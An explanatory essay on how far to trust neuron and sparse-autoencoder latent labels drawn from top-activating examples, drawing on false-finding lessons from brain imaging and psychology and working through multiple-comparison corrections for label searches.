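# How far to trust neuron explanations read from top-activating examples

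## What a neuron label is and how it is made

A neuron label is a short description, usually a phrase, of what one component inside a neural network responds to, such as "days of the week" or "legal terms and court case references". Researchers write labels because a trained network doesn't come with a description of what each neuron does, and a language model may contain hundreds of thousands of neurons or far more. The common method is to run a large collection of text or images through the network, pick out the handful of inputs on which a component gives its highest values, and describe what those inputs share. Determining whether the description is correct is a separate and harder problem.

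The best-known case comes from Anthropic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) split the internal state of the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of components and ranked texts by how strongly each component responded to them. For component 31,164,353 of the largest set, the top 20 texts included one by a traveller trying to reach the Golden Gate Bridge before sunset, one about another structure whose colouring people compare to the bridge's, one about the huge park next to the bridge, and a scrap of dialogue about a fort beneath it. The shared subject is easy to see, and the paper labelled the component "Golden Gate Bridge".

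### Units, activations and latents

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the previous layer's list. A neuron is a single position in such a list, and its activation is the number at that position for a given input. Language models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), so a neuron has one activation per token. Researchers who want one number for a whole text often use the neuron's highest activation in that text.

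Other quantities inside a network also give one number per input. A direction, for instance, is a weighted sum of all the numbers in a layer. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) uses one set of formulas for neurons, directions and several related quantities, and "unit" here means any of them. A unit fires on an input when its activation exceeds a chosen threshold. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) counts any activation above zero, while Yan and colleagues count only the top 5% in their simulations. The inputs a unit fires on can look more consistent under the stricter rule.

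Neurons were the obvious things to label first, but many of them seemed to have no single meaning. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire who took part in much of the early work, recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to several unrelated things, are called polysemantic. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) give the usual explanation, called superposition, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. It holds that a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions, and any one neuron takes part in several.

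The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo that mixing. It is an auxiliary network with two steps. From the model's list of activations, x, the first step computes a new and usually much longer list, each entry of which has the form

f(x) = max(0, w · x + b),

with weights w and an offset b that the autoencoder learns separately for each entry. The second step multiplies every entry by a learned direction and adds up the results, and the sum should come out as close to x as possible. Training minimises the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty that grows with the size of the entries. Because of the penalty, using many entries at once is expensive, so on any given token nearly all of them are zero. Each entry is an SAE latent.

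The Golden Gate component is a latent of this kind. It belongs to an autoencoder with 33,554,432 latents, the largest of three that Templeton and colleagues trained on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty, kept only the k largest entries on each token and set the rest to zero. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations this way. Like neurons, latents have no labels after training, and there are many more of them to label.

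Cammarata no longer thinks the untangling is necessary. He argues that the field, himself included, misread the early evidence for superposition. From preliminary audits, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. The estimate depends on the threshold for counting weak activations. If he is right, neurons are better candidates for labels than most researchers assumed for several years, though someone still has to write the labels and test whether they are accurate.

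### Three ways to write a label

The oldest way to label a unit is for a researcher to rank the dataset by the unit's activation, look at the top ten or twenty inputs with the strongest tokens or image regions highlighted, and write down whatever seems to link them. Researchers can also look beyond the top examples for some units. Cunningham and colleagues counted which tokens activated one latent at every strength and found mostly apostrophes throughout, with other punctuation at lower activations. This counting only works for units that respond to a small set of tokens. For more abstract units, someone has to read whole passages, and people read few of them.

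Another approach chooses the label by searching a fixed list of concepts, instead of having a reader write one. Bau and colleagues introduced the first well-known version, Network Dissection, in 2017 for image models. It needs a dataset in which people have marked the pixels where each concept appears. The algorithm treats the unit as either on or off at each pixel, depending on its activation there. For each concept, it then divides the number of pixels where the unit is on and the concept is present by the number where at least one of these is true. The concept with the highest ratio becomes the label. CLIP-Dissect, which Oikarinen and Weng published in 2023, does not need hand-marked data because it uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text, to score how well each concept fits each image.

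Yan and colleagues write the whole family as one formula:

label = the concept c in the list C for which sim(f, c) is largest,

where f is the unit and sim is any measure of agreement between the two. The formula makes a pair of limits easy to see. A concept that is missing from C can never become the label, however well it would have fitted. And a finite list always has a best match, so the search returns a label for every unit, including a unit that nothing on the list describes well.

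*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes later methods that allow a wider range of labels. Compositional Explanations allows logical combinations such as "cat OR dog", which suit polysemantic units. Linear Explanations uses weighted sums such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. Another variant divides a unit's activation range into five bands and labels each one separately, because the plain compositional method described only the highest activations.

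The third approach, now the usual one for language models, is to have a language model write the description in free text. A forerunner, MILAN, was a small network trained to describe the images that most activate a unit. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) set the pattern in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They had GPT-4 read text excerpts together with a neuron's activations and write a short account of when the neuron fires. They did this for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, there were 307,200 neurons, too many to label by hand. OpenAI also reported there that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly when a model used them to predict activations, and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those people wrote.

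SAE researchers took over the procedure almost at once. Cunningham and colleagues describe theirs step by step:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of a public collection of web text, and record the latent's activation on every token.
2. Rescale the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
3. Keep the 20 fragments with the highest activations.
4. Give five of these to GPT-4, with the rescaled numbers attached, and ask it to suggest when the latent fires.

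The model that writes the label (the explainer) works from five 64-token fragments out of fifty thousand. That is 320 tokens out of 3.2 million, or one in ten thousand, and all of them come from fragments chosen for their extreme activation.

Labels that seem reasonable vary in how well they predict activations. Cunningham and colleagues print the labels for the first five latents of one layer. The order of the latents is arbitrary, so these five were not selected for having good labels. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" predicted activations on other fragments fairly well, with a correlation of 0.55, but "Actions performed by a subject or object" had no predictive value, with a correlation of −0.11.

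Language models also sometimes miss patterns that concern the next or previous token when they explain neurons, as Cunningham and colleagues note. Cammarata found an example in his own audits. A neuron labelled "Titanic" seemed to have unrelated functions, and often it was detecting that the word "boat" came next, which his tool missed because it only used the preceding text. Even so, according to *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), using language models to write explanations has become standard for both neurons and SAE latents. Some newer systems give the explainer more evidence. For example, MAIA, a labelling agent for image models, can generate or edit images to test a guess before settling on a description.

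### What a label can mean

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" on a unit may mean any of three things. It may mean that the texts that activate the unit most strongly are about the bridge. It may mean that whenever the unit fires, weakly or strongly, the bridge is in the text. Or it may mean that later layers use the unit's activation as information about the bridge, and that changing the activation would change what the model writes about the bridge. Because the same label fits all three claims, it is easy to shift from one to another without noticing.

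There is evidence on each claim about the Golden Gate latent. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well roughly 1,000 activating examples matched the label. The strongest examples all matched closely, so the claim about them is very well supported.

Templeton and colleagues report that the feature's weaker activations include other monuments, similar bridges and nearby tourist attractions. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out from the published graph that Anthropic's own rubric rates the text at the median activation as irrelevant to the bridge. According to the post, the label fits only at very high activations, which make up less than 10% of the total, and the name is like calling water "the drowning liquid". The 10% figure is an estimate by eye and deserves little weight, but nothing in Templeton and colleagues' description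 contradicts the general point.

Anthropic increased the latent's activation and let the public talk to the resulting model. *Golden Gate Claude* reports that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge, which is evidence that the latent can influence behaviour in the way its name suggests. According to the forum post, though, the researchers held the latent at ten times its highest recorded activation. Its effect at that level need not resemble its effect when it is weakly active in an ordinary sentence about a museum.

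Most labels rest on the top examples alone, which bear directly only on the claim about the strongest activations. Learning what a unit responds to across its range requires sampling that range, and learning what it does requires changing it and observing the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or tracking the number of sentences. The top examples would look identical in both cases, and so would the label. Huang and colleagues make the same distinction between information that a unit encodes and information that the model uses.

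### Recall and precision

Recall and precision measure how well a label fits the unit's whole range of activations. Recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that match the label, so a label with low recall misses much of what makes the unit fire. Precision is the share of inputs matching the label that activate the unit, so a label with low precision is too broad.

In an invented example, a unit fires on 1,000 texts in a collection of 1,000,000. A researcher reads the 20 texts with the highest activations, finds the same concept in every one, and writes it down as the label. The concept occurs in 20,000 texts in the collection, including 300 of the 1,000 on which the unit fires.

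| | Unit fires | Unit does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 300 | 19,700 | 20,000 |
| Concept absent | 700 | 979,300 | 980,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 300 out of 1,000, or 30%. Precision is 300 out of 20,000, or 1.5%. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.03, where 1 is perfect. All 20 of the top examples fit the label, but they are a poor guide to the other 980 texts on which the unit fires, because only 280 of those (29%) contain the concept.

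The label still has some value as a first guess. The concept occurs in 2% of all texts, so if it were unrelated to the unit, about 20 of the 1,000 would contain it by chance. The actual number is fifteen times that. The association is real and strongest at the top of the activation range, but it does not justify treating the label as a description of the unit.

Real labels fail on both precision and recall. Gao and colleagues discuss a unit in the Bills data that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The explanation that it activates on every "stop" has good recall, because the word is present whenever the unit fires, but poor precision, because the unit is silent on most uses of the word. The explanation still received a high score. They expect this kind of failure to get worse as autoencoders grow and their latents become more specific. Huang and colleagues found a neuron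 labeled "days of the week" that fired on Wednesday in one test sentence but not on Thursday in another, which counts against the label's precision. The neuron also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which counts against its recall.

Papers disagree about which measure to call precision and which to call recall. Huang and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire, and their terms match the definitions above. Yan and colleagues treat the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the names. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for the reliable presence of the concept when the latent is active, which is recall as defined above.

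The distinction also explains a weakness in many human studies of labels. Researchers usually show raters the top inputs and ask how well the label matches them. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this measures only recall, and only for the highest activations. In the million-text example, every rater would give the label full marks.

### What rests on the labels

Top examples are still the usual evidence because they are easy to collect and read, and are good for suggesting hypotheses. In a random sample of twenty texts from the million, the example unit would fire on an average of 0.02, so a reader without the ranking would almost never see it fire. Thorough annotation is expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate that having three people annotate every image in a dataset for a single label would cost about $600.

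Researchers once had very large hopes for these labels. Cunningham and colleagues mention the ambition of "enumerative safety", a complete list of what a model's units represent that could be used to guarantee that the model would not deceive anyone. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since moved towards narrower goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind interpretability team's turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models into interpretable components towards safety work that should be useful within 6 to 18 months. Much of that work involves monitoring a model's internal activations for problems that are not stated in its output, and investigating why a model misbehaved.

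Some newer tools describe a whole activation vector in a paragraph of text instead of labeling one unit at a time. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used one to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and checked the findings with independent methods.

Monitoring probably needs fewer labels than a complete inventory would, but it depends more on each one being accurate. Suppose an engineer trusts the label of the unit from the million-text example and sets an alarm for whenever the unit fires. Of the 1,000 alarms, 700 will be false, and 19,700 texts that do contain the concept will not trigger an alarm. Raising the threshold to the level of the top 20 would remove the false alarms but leave 19,980 of the 20,000 texts that contain the concept undetected.

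## What psychology and brain imaging learned about false findings

Someone who labels a unit searches a large body of data for a pattern and reports the best one found. Psychologists and brain-imaging researchers had long worked in much the same way, and between 2009 and 2015 several papers showed how easily this produces false or exaggerated findings. Closely related mistakes occur in neuron labelling.

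### The dead salmon

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain in small cubes called voxels, about 130,000 in a typical scan. Researchers usually test each voxel separately for a difference between two conditions, such as looking at photographs and resting. They keep the voxels whose p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the voxel doesn't respond, falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.001 and 130,000 unresponsive voxels, about 130 will pass by chance.

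In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) demonstrated the problem by scanning a dead salmon. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, asked it to judge what each person was feeling, and ran an ordinary analysis. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed the 0.001 threshold, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. Chance alone would produce about eight on average, and false positives tend to cluster because the analysis blends each voxel with its neighbours. They then applied two standard corrections for the number of tests. One limits the probability of any false positive, and the other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false findings among those accepted. No voxel survived either correction, even when they relaxed the limit to 0.25.

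Many people remember only the 16 voxels. Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People* reported that some bloggers took the result to mean the fish was still thinking, or had a soul. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) found that researchers still regularly cite the study as evidence that fMRI is unreliable. They blame the study's only brain image, which showed the uncorrected result, while the corrected result appeared only in the text. They also scanned another dead fish and again found clusters before correction and none after.

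Most published work at the time used a correction. In the later journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted fMRI studies from 2008 in five journals, and their figures add up to 347 of 490 studies (71%) that used one. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 did. Bennett told Live Science that he was addressing the minority who left it out.

Researchers labelling neurons can make this mistake when they search for a match. If they compare a unit with a thousand concepts, the best match will look fairly good even if the unit has nothing to do with any of them. The same thing happens when they start from a concept, such as deception, and search thousands of units for the one whose activation follows it most closely.

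### Measuring an effect on the data that revealed it

Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent a second error, which concerns the size of an effect. Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, started from correlations between brain activity and personality that seemed too high to be possible. Unreliable measurements weaken a correlation:

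expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B).

Personality questionnaires rarely have a reliability above 0.8, and fMRI measures seldom exceed 0.7. Even a perfect underlying relationship between the two should therefore produce a measured correlation of just under 0.75, yet published correlations of 0.8 and 0.9 were common.

Vul and colleagues asked the researchers behind 55 articles how they had computed their correlations, and 53 replied. In 28 cases, the researchers had correlated every voxel with the personality score, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. When Vul and colleagues did this with random numbers representing 10 people and 10,000 voxels, they obtained very high correlations and a convincing scatter plot. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found a group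 whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island.

Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call the practice double dipping. They found at least one instance in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In one demonstration, they used real brain scans to predict what category of object a person was looking at and which of two tasks the person was doing. When they picked the voxels using all the data, both predictions were over 90% accurate, where chance is 50%. They got equally high accuracy when they replaced the scans with random numbers. When they picked the voxels using separate data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. With the real scans, accuracy fell to chance for the task and to about 75% for the object category, which was still statistically significant. The circular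 analysis had exaggerated a real effect for object category and created a false one for task, and the original results gave no way to tell which was real.

The researchers whom Vul and colleagues criticised had a reasonable defence. Their reply, *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009), argued that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid one-step method of finding reliable regions, and that the survey had only asked how people plotted their data. With a proper correction, such a search can establish that a correlation exists. Vul and colleagues accepted this in principle, though they doubted some of the corrections in use. But the size of the correlation is still inflated. Kriegeskorte and colleagues likewise did not think that all 57 papers were wrong in their main claims.

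An explainer writes a neuron's label to fit the top-activating examples, so the label is almost guaranteed to score high on those same examples. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that the label fits other examples.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) used real participants and legitimate statistics to reach the false conclusion that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" makes people younger. The 20 students in the report averaged 20.1 years old if they had heard that song and 21.5 if they had heard an instrumental track (p = 0.040).

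They then disclosed what they had left out. The study had 34 students and a third song. They had asked a dozen questions, including the students' political orientation and the square root of 100, and had looked at the results after roughly every ten participants to decide whether to continue. The effect also depended on adjusting for the age of each student's father, without which p was 0.33.

In simulations, a test's false-positive rate rose from 5% to 9.5% if the researcher could choose between two outcome measures or their average, and to 7.7% if the researcher could add ten participants per group after a nonsignificant first result. Allowing both choices, along with optional adjustments and optional dropping of a condition, raised the rate to 60.7%. Simmons and colleagues rejected a stricter significance threshold as a remedy because nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given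 result.

People who label neurons are similarly free to choose the dataset, the number of examples, the explainer's prompt, the scoring method and the threshold above which a unit counts as firing. If they try several settings and keep the one with the most sensible labels, they can reach a false result without doing anything that looks improper.

Analysis choices can change the result even when nobody is looking for a particular answer. For *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), 70 teams analysed the same scans of 108 people and reported whether the data supported each of nine hypotheses fixed in advance. No two teams used the same procedure. For one hypothesis, 84% of the teams found a significant effect. About 6% did for each of three others, and between 21% and 37% did for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority,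 out of a possible maximum of 50%.

Before the teams applied thresholds, many of their brain maps were strongly correlated, and the differences were mostly in the strength of the effect rather than its location. Taylor and colleagues think most readers overlooked this when they took the teams' disagreement as evidence that fMRI analysis is unreliable. A strict cut-off turns a small difference in strength into a yes from one team and a no from another. The original study is consistent with this explanation, because applying one threshold and one definition of each brain region to every team's map left about as much disagreement as before. A verdict that a neuron label is "right" or "wrong" will be unstable in the same way if many labels score close to the cut-off, so it helps to publish the scores too.

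### Repeating published studies

In the best-known test of a whole field, the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals (*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, 2015). It used the original materials where it could get them and larger samples where needed to detect the original effects. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with 36% of the replications. The effects in the replications were on average half as large as in the originals.

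A failed replication does not prove that the first study was wrong. Simmons and colleagues had pointed out that null results have many possible causes, and the original researchers could reasonably suspect a difference in participants or procedure. The success rate also depends on how success is defined. In the 2015 project, 47% of the original effects fell inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, a more generous measure than the one that gave 36%. The Psychologist quoted the project's researchers, who saw the results as science correcting itself and rejected the idea that they were a defeat for psychology.

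*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a later and larger project, tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The results were mixed. Success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging success, with a median of 49.3%. The researchers note that some decline was to be expected because they repeated only positive results. Results that just pass a threshold often owe something to luck, so they tend to be weaker when repeated.

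The same applies to the labels that papers present as examples. When a researcher picks the clearest units out of thousands, the labels will probably do worse on a second test, even if many of them are basically right. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this problem by printing an unselected set. The share of neuron labels found to be correct will probably also vary with the measure, about as widely as it did for these 274 claims.

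### The reforms and their results

To reduce false findings, psychologists and brain-imaging researchers began to preregister studies, which means writing down the hypothesis and the analysis before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews this plan and agrees to publish the result whatever it is. Researchers also use one part of the data to find an effect and another to test it, set stricter significance thresholds when they run more tests, and collect larger samples.

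These methods have clearly caught errors. In *Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?*, researchers searched half of their brain scans for regions whose volume was related to political views, correcting for multiple comparisons. They found a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain. They preregistered this finding and tested it in the other half, where it did not hold up. If they had stopped after the first half, they would have had a finding that was significant after correction but probably false.

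Small samples can mislead even when the plan is fixed in advance. *How strong is the rhythm of perception?* reports a registered replication of a hearing experiment, run by several teams. The best and worst teams' results differed so much that, working alone, the two teams might have reached opposite conclusions. Comparing the extremes exaggerates the typical difference between teams, but a reader of a single small study can't tell where in the range it falls.

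Preregistration has limits as well. The 70 teams had their hypotheses in advance and still disagreed, because a hypothesis doesn't specify most of the analysis. The 2020 study concluded that preregistration reduces researchers' freedom but doesn't remove the variation between defensible analyses, and it recommended running several analyses on the same data. Statistical corrections can also be faulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies the history of brain imaging to neural networks, cites work from 2016 showing that widely used fMRI procedures inflated false-positive rates.

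Some researchers misunderstood the advice. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2018) quote a 2012 article that cited their earlier paper to justify a small sample, arguing that a larger one might have produced a false positive. They had in fact asked for at least 20 participants per condition.

It is harder to tell whether published findings became more reliable overall, because the success rate from the 2026 replications pools papers from before the reforms with papers from their early years. The case for splitting the data is stronger than the case for the other reforms. It rests on a statistical argument and on direct demonstrations with random numbers, so it does not depend on whether the field as a whole improved.

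### How far the comparison goes

Neural networks are much easier to study than people. A network gives essentially the same activation each time it is run on the same text, and researchers can record every unit without scanner noise. Collecting fresh data takes only computing time. The comparison of many analyses took 70 teams up to 100 days in brain imaging, but researchers studying neuron labels could run one as a loop over datasets, thresholds and prompts. They can also easily build control networks with random weights, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing explanations against them. Researchers who label neurons therefore have less excuse than psychologists for skipping these checks.

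Samples in labelling are small mainly by choice. An explainer reads only a few fragments because reading takes effort, but millions of texts may be available for testing. With that much data, even a weak match can be statistically significant, so the size of the agreement between label and unit matters far more than the p-value. In the invented example from the first section, the overlap between the label and the unit is more than 60 standard deviations above chance, yet the label misses 70% of the texts that activate the unit.

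Neuron explanations also often go wrong in a different way. The salmon's voxels were responding to nothing, but a unit's top-activating examples really do activate it, so the usual risk is that the description is too broad, too narrow, or based on the wrong shared property. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, but that the deeper difficulty is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. OpenAI's full-stop neuron is a simple example, because a larger sample of ordinary text would not settle what it is for.

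A claim that sparse autoencoders generally produce accurate labels needs evidence from several models and several training runs, however many texts are tested, for the same reason that psychologists need more than one participant. One model is enough for a claim about that model alone, such as that a particular latent in Claude 3 Sonnet responds to the Golden Gate Bridge.

Labelling is worse off than brain imaging because it has far more possible findings. Bennett and colleagues asked one fixed question of 8,064 voxels. The largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet has 33.5 million latents, about 260 times the number of voxels in a typical human scan, and an explainer can propose any phrase in the language for each latent. Nobody can count the phrases it might have chosen, so an exact correction for that search is impossible, much as Simmons and colleagues found for researchers' choices. Testing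 on fresh texts avoids this problem because each latent then has one fixed label. But there are still 33.5 million labels to test, and if all of them were worthless, about 33,500 would pass at a threshold of 0.001.

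## Correcting for the number of labels and neurons searched

Labelling a whole network means comparing every unit with every concept. With 10,000 units and 1,000 concepts, there are ten million pairs, and some of them will match by chance, as with the salmon's voxels. If the concepts come from a fixed list, we can work out how many.

### How often an irrelevant concept fits

Suppose that 5% of the texts in a dataset mention sport, and that sport has nothing to do with a certain unit. As far as sport is concerned, the unit's top ten texts are then like ten texts drawn at random, and the number that mention it follows the binomial distribution:

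P(exactly k of 10) = (10 choose k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(10 − k).

Adding the terms from k = 4 upwards gives 0.00103, so about one unit in a thousand will have four or more matches. A reader who found sport in four of the ten texts might well record sport as a label, especially if the unit seemed to have several meanings.

But the reader checks for many concepts, not only sport. If there are 1,000 concepts, each present in 5% of texts and independent of the others, the probability that none of them fits four or more of a unit's top ten texts by chance is (1 − 0.00103)^1000, or about 0.36. So among 10,000 units that respond to nothing on the list, about 6,400 would have at least one concept that fits four or more. Every unit would almost certainly have a concept that fits at least three.

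Real concepts overlap (texts about football are also about sport), so a list of 1,000 behaves like a somewhat shorter list of independent concepts, and the true figure would be below 64%. But an explainer who can use any phrase has far more than 1,000 to choose from.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes a small demonstration on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with whether the sentence was positive or negative. Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, although an untrained network has learned nothing about sentiment. The paper describes this as the easy case, because correcting for the number of tests should remove these false positives.

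### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the error probability a researcher will tolerate by the number of tests. It works whether or not the tests are independent, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is never greater than the sum of their probabilities. To keep the chance of any false match across 1,000 concepts to at most 5%, each match must have a p-value of at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Five matches out of ten give a p-value of 0.000064, which is slightly too high, while six give 0.0000028, which is low enough.

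For 10,000 units there are ten million tests, and the threshold drops to 0.000000005. Seven matches no longer suffice, and a concept needs eight. These numbers are for a concept found in 5% of texts. They change a good deal with the frequency of the concept:

| Share of texts containing the concept | Matches needed out of 10, one unit | Matches needed out of 10, for 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 4 |
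| 1% | 4 | 6 |
| 5% | 6 | 8 |
| 20% | 9 | more than 10 |

A concept in the bottom row appears in all ten texts about once in ten million tries, so a grid of ten million cells should contain about one perfect match by chance. Ten examples are too few to establish such a common concept across a whole network. Twenty examples are enough if the concept fits at least 17 of them.

The correction makes little difference to good labels. Searching all 33.5 million latents of Claude 3 Sonnet's largest autoencoder instead of one unit, with the same 1,000 concepts, raises the number of matches required from six to ten for a concept that appears in 5% of ordinary text. "Golden Gate Bridge" is far rarer than that and appears throughout its latent's top examples, so it would pass easily. Labels are at risk if they fit only about half of the examples or describe something common.

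Bonferroni guards against even one false match anywhere in the grid. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead. It has three steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with 0.05 × k/m.
3. Find the largest k that meets this limit, and accept that result and every one ranked above it.

If a researcher accepts every result with a p-value up to t, at most m × t of the accepted results should be due to chance. Dividing m × t by k, the number accepted, estimates the share that is false, and the rule keeps this estimate at or below 5%.

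The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold depends on how much real structure the search finds. In the grid of ten million cells, about 28 should reach six or more matches by chance. If at least 551 cells reach six matches, chance accounts for no more than 5% of them, and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts them all, while Bonferroni would still require eight matches. If only 100 cells reached six matches, chance could explain more than a quarter of them, and Benjamini-Hochberg would also require more than six.

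Geneticists label groups of genes in much the same way. *Bayesian Nonparametric Factor Analysis via Marginalized Dirichlet Process Column Clustering* (2026) used a statistical model to group genes into eight factors, then compared the top 50 genes of each factor with 50 known gene sets. Bonferroni correction for the 400 comparisons set the significance threshold at 0.000125. The best match shared 26 of its 50 genes with a known set, and its p-value was about 40,000 times smaller than the threshold. Two weaker matches had p-values below 0.05 but failed Bonferroni, and Benjamini-Hochberg would have accepted one of them. Another factor had no significant match, even though its genes made biological sense together, because none of the 50 sets covered that kind of signalling.

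Benjamini-Hochberg suits a catalogue of labels better than Bonferroni does. Someone browsing 10,000 labels can tolerate a few hundred mistakes, and would lose many good labels by trying to avoid every mistake. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) gives the same reason for the method's wide use in exploratory work. Bonferroni is better when an important decision depends on one label, for example when an engineer searches every unit for the one that best tracks deception and then attaches an alarm to it.

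The 5% is also an average over everything accepted, so a reader who picks the twenty most surprising labels from the catalogue may end up with a much higher share of false ones. The tests can also be dependent, since many units fire on the same texts. Carlson (2025) points out in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* that Benjamini and Hochberg's original method assumes independence or a known kind of dependence. Bonferroni needs no such assumption, but it misses more real effects.

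### A margin of error for the best match

Many methods score every concept on a whole dataset, instead of counting matches in ten texts, and then choose the concept with the highest score. That score is likely to be too high because the same data are used to choose the concept and to score it, a problem Vul and Kriegeskorte found in brain imaging. Theorem 3.1 in Yan et al. bounds the overestimate.

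The theorem compares a concept's measured score on n inputs with its true score over all the inputs the dataset was drawn from. For a single concept chosen in advance, the measured score differs from the true one by more than a margin r(δ) with probability at most δ. When a search covers |C| concepts, Yan and colleagues use the wider margin r(δ/|C|), so each concept's error exceeds the margin with probability at most δ/|C|. The probability that any of the errors does is at most the sum, |C| × δ/|C| = δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score is within the margin of its true score, including the score of the concept the search selects.

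This step, called a union bound, applies the Bonferroni correction to the concept list. It also divides the allowed probability of error by the number of candidates, but it gives a margin of error instead of a yes-or-no result.

One common score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Take one random input that contains the concept and one that doesn't. AUROC is the probability that the unit's activation is higher on the input with the concept. A unit that ignores the concept scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. For this score the margin is

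r(δ) = √( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ),

where ρ is the share of inputs containing the concept.

The validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, is a realistic case. It has 50,000 images in 1,000 classes, so each class has a frequency of 0.001. For a single concept at 95% confidence, ln(2/0.05) is 3.69 and the denominator is 99.9, which gives a margin of ±0.19. Yan and colleagues ran one labelling method with a list of 20,000 English words, which raises the logarithm to 13.6 and the margin to ±0.37. A concept unrelated to the unit could then score as high as 0.87 without contradicting the theorem, and a top-scoring concept with a score of 0.95 would be guaranteed a true score of only 0.58 or more. Reducing this margin to ±0.05 would take about 2.7 million images.

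The margin is wide mostly because the concepts are rare. 50,000 images contain only 50 examples of each class. Lengthening the list from one concept to 20,000 almost doubles the margin, which depends on the list's length only through a logarithm. If each concept appeared in 5% of the images, the margin for the same list of 20,000 would be only ±0.05.

The theorem covers one unit at a time. Extending the same division to 10,000 units widens the margin for the rare concept to ±0.48, which guarantees almost nothing. A corollary compares the winning concept with the best concept on the list. The margin doubles in this comparison because the winner may have scored too high and the best concept too low. A margin of ±0.37 therefore allows a gap of 0.74, which is more than the difference in score between a useless label and a perfect one.

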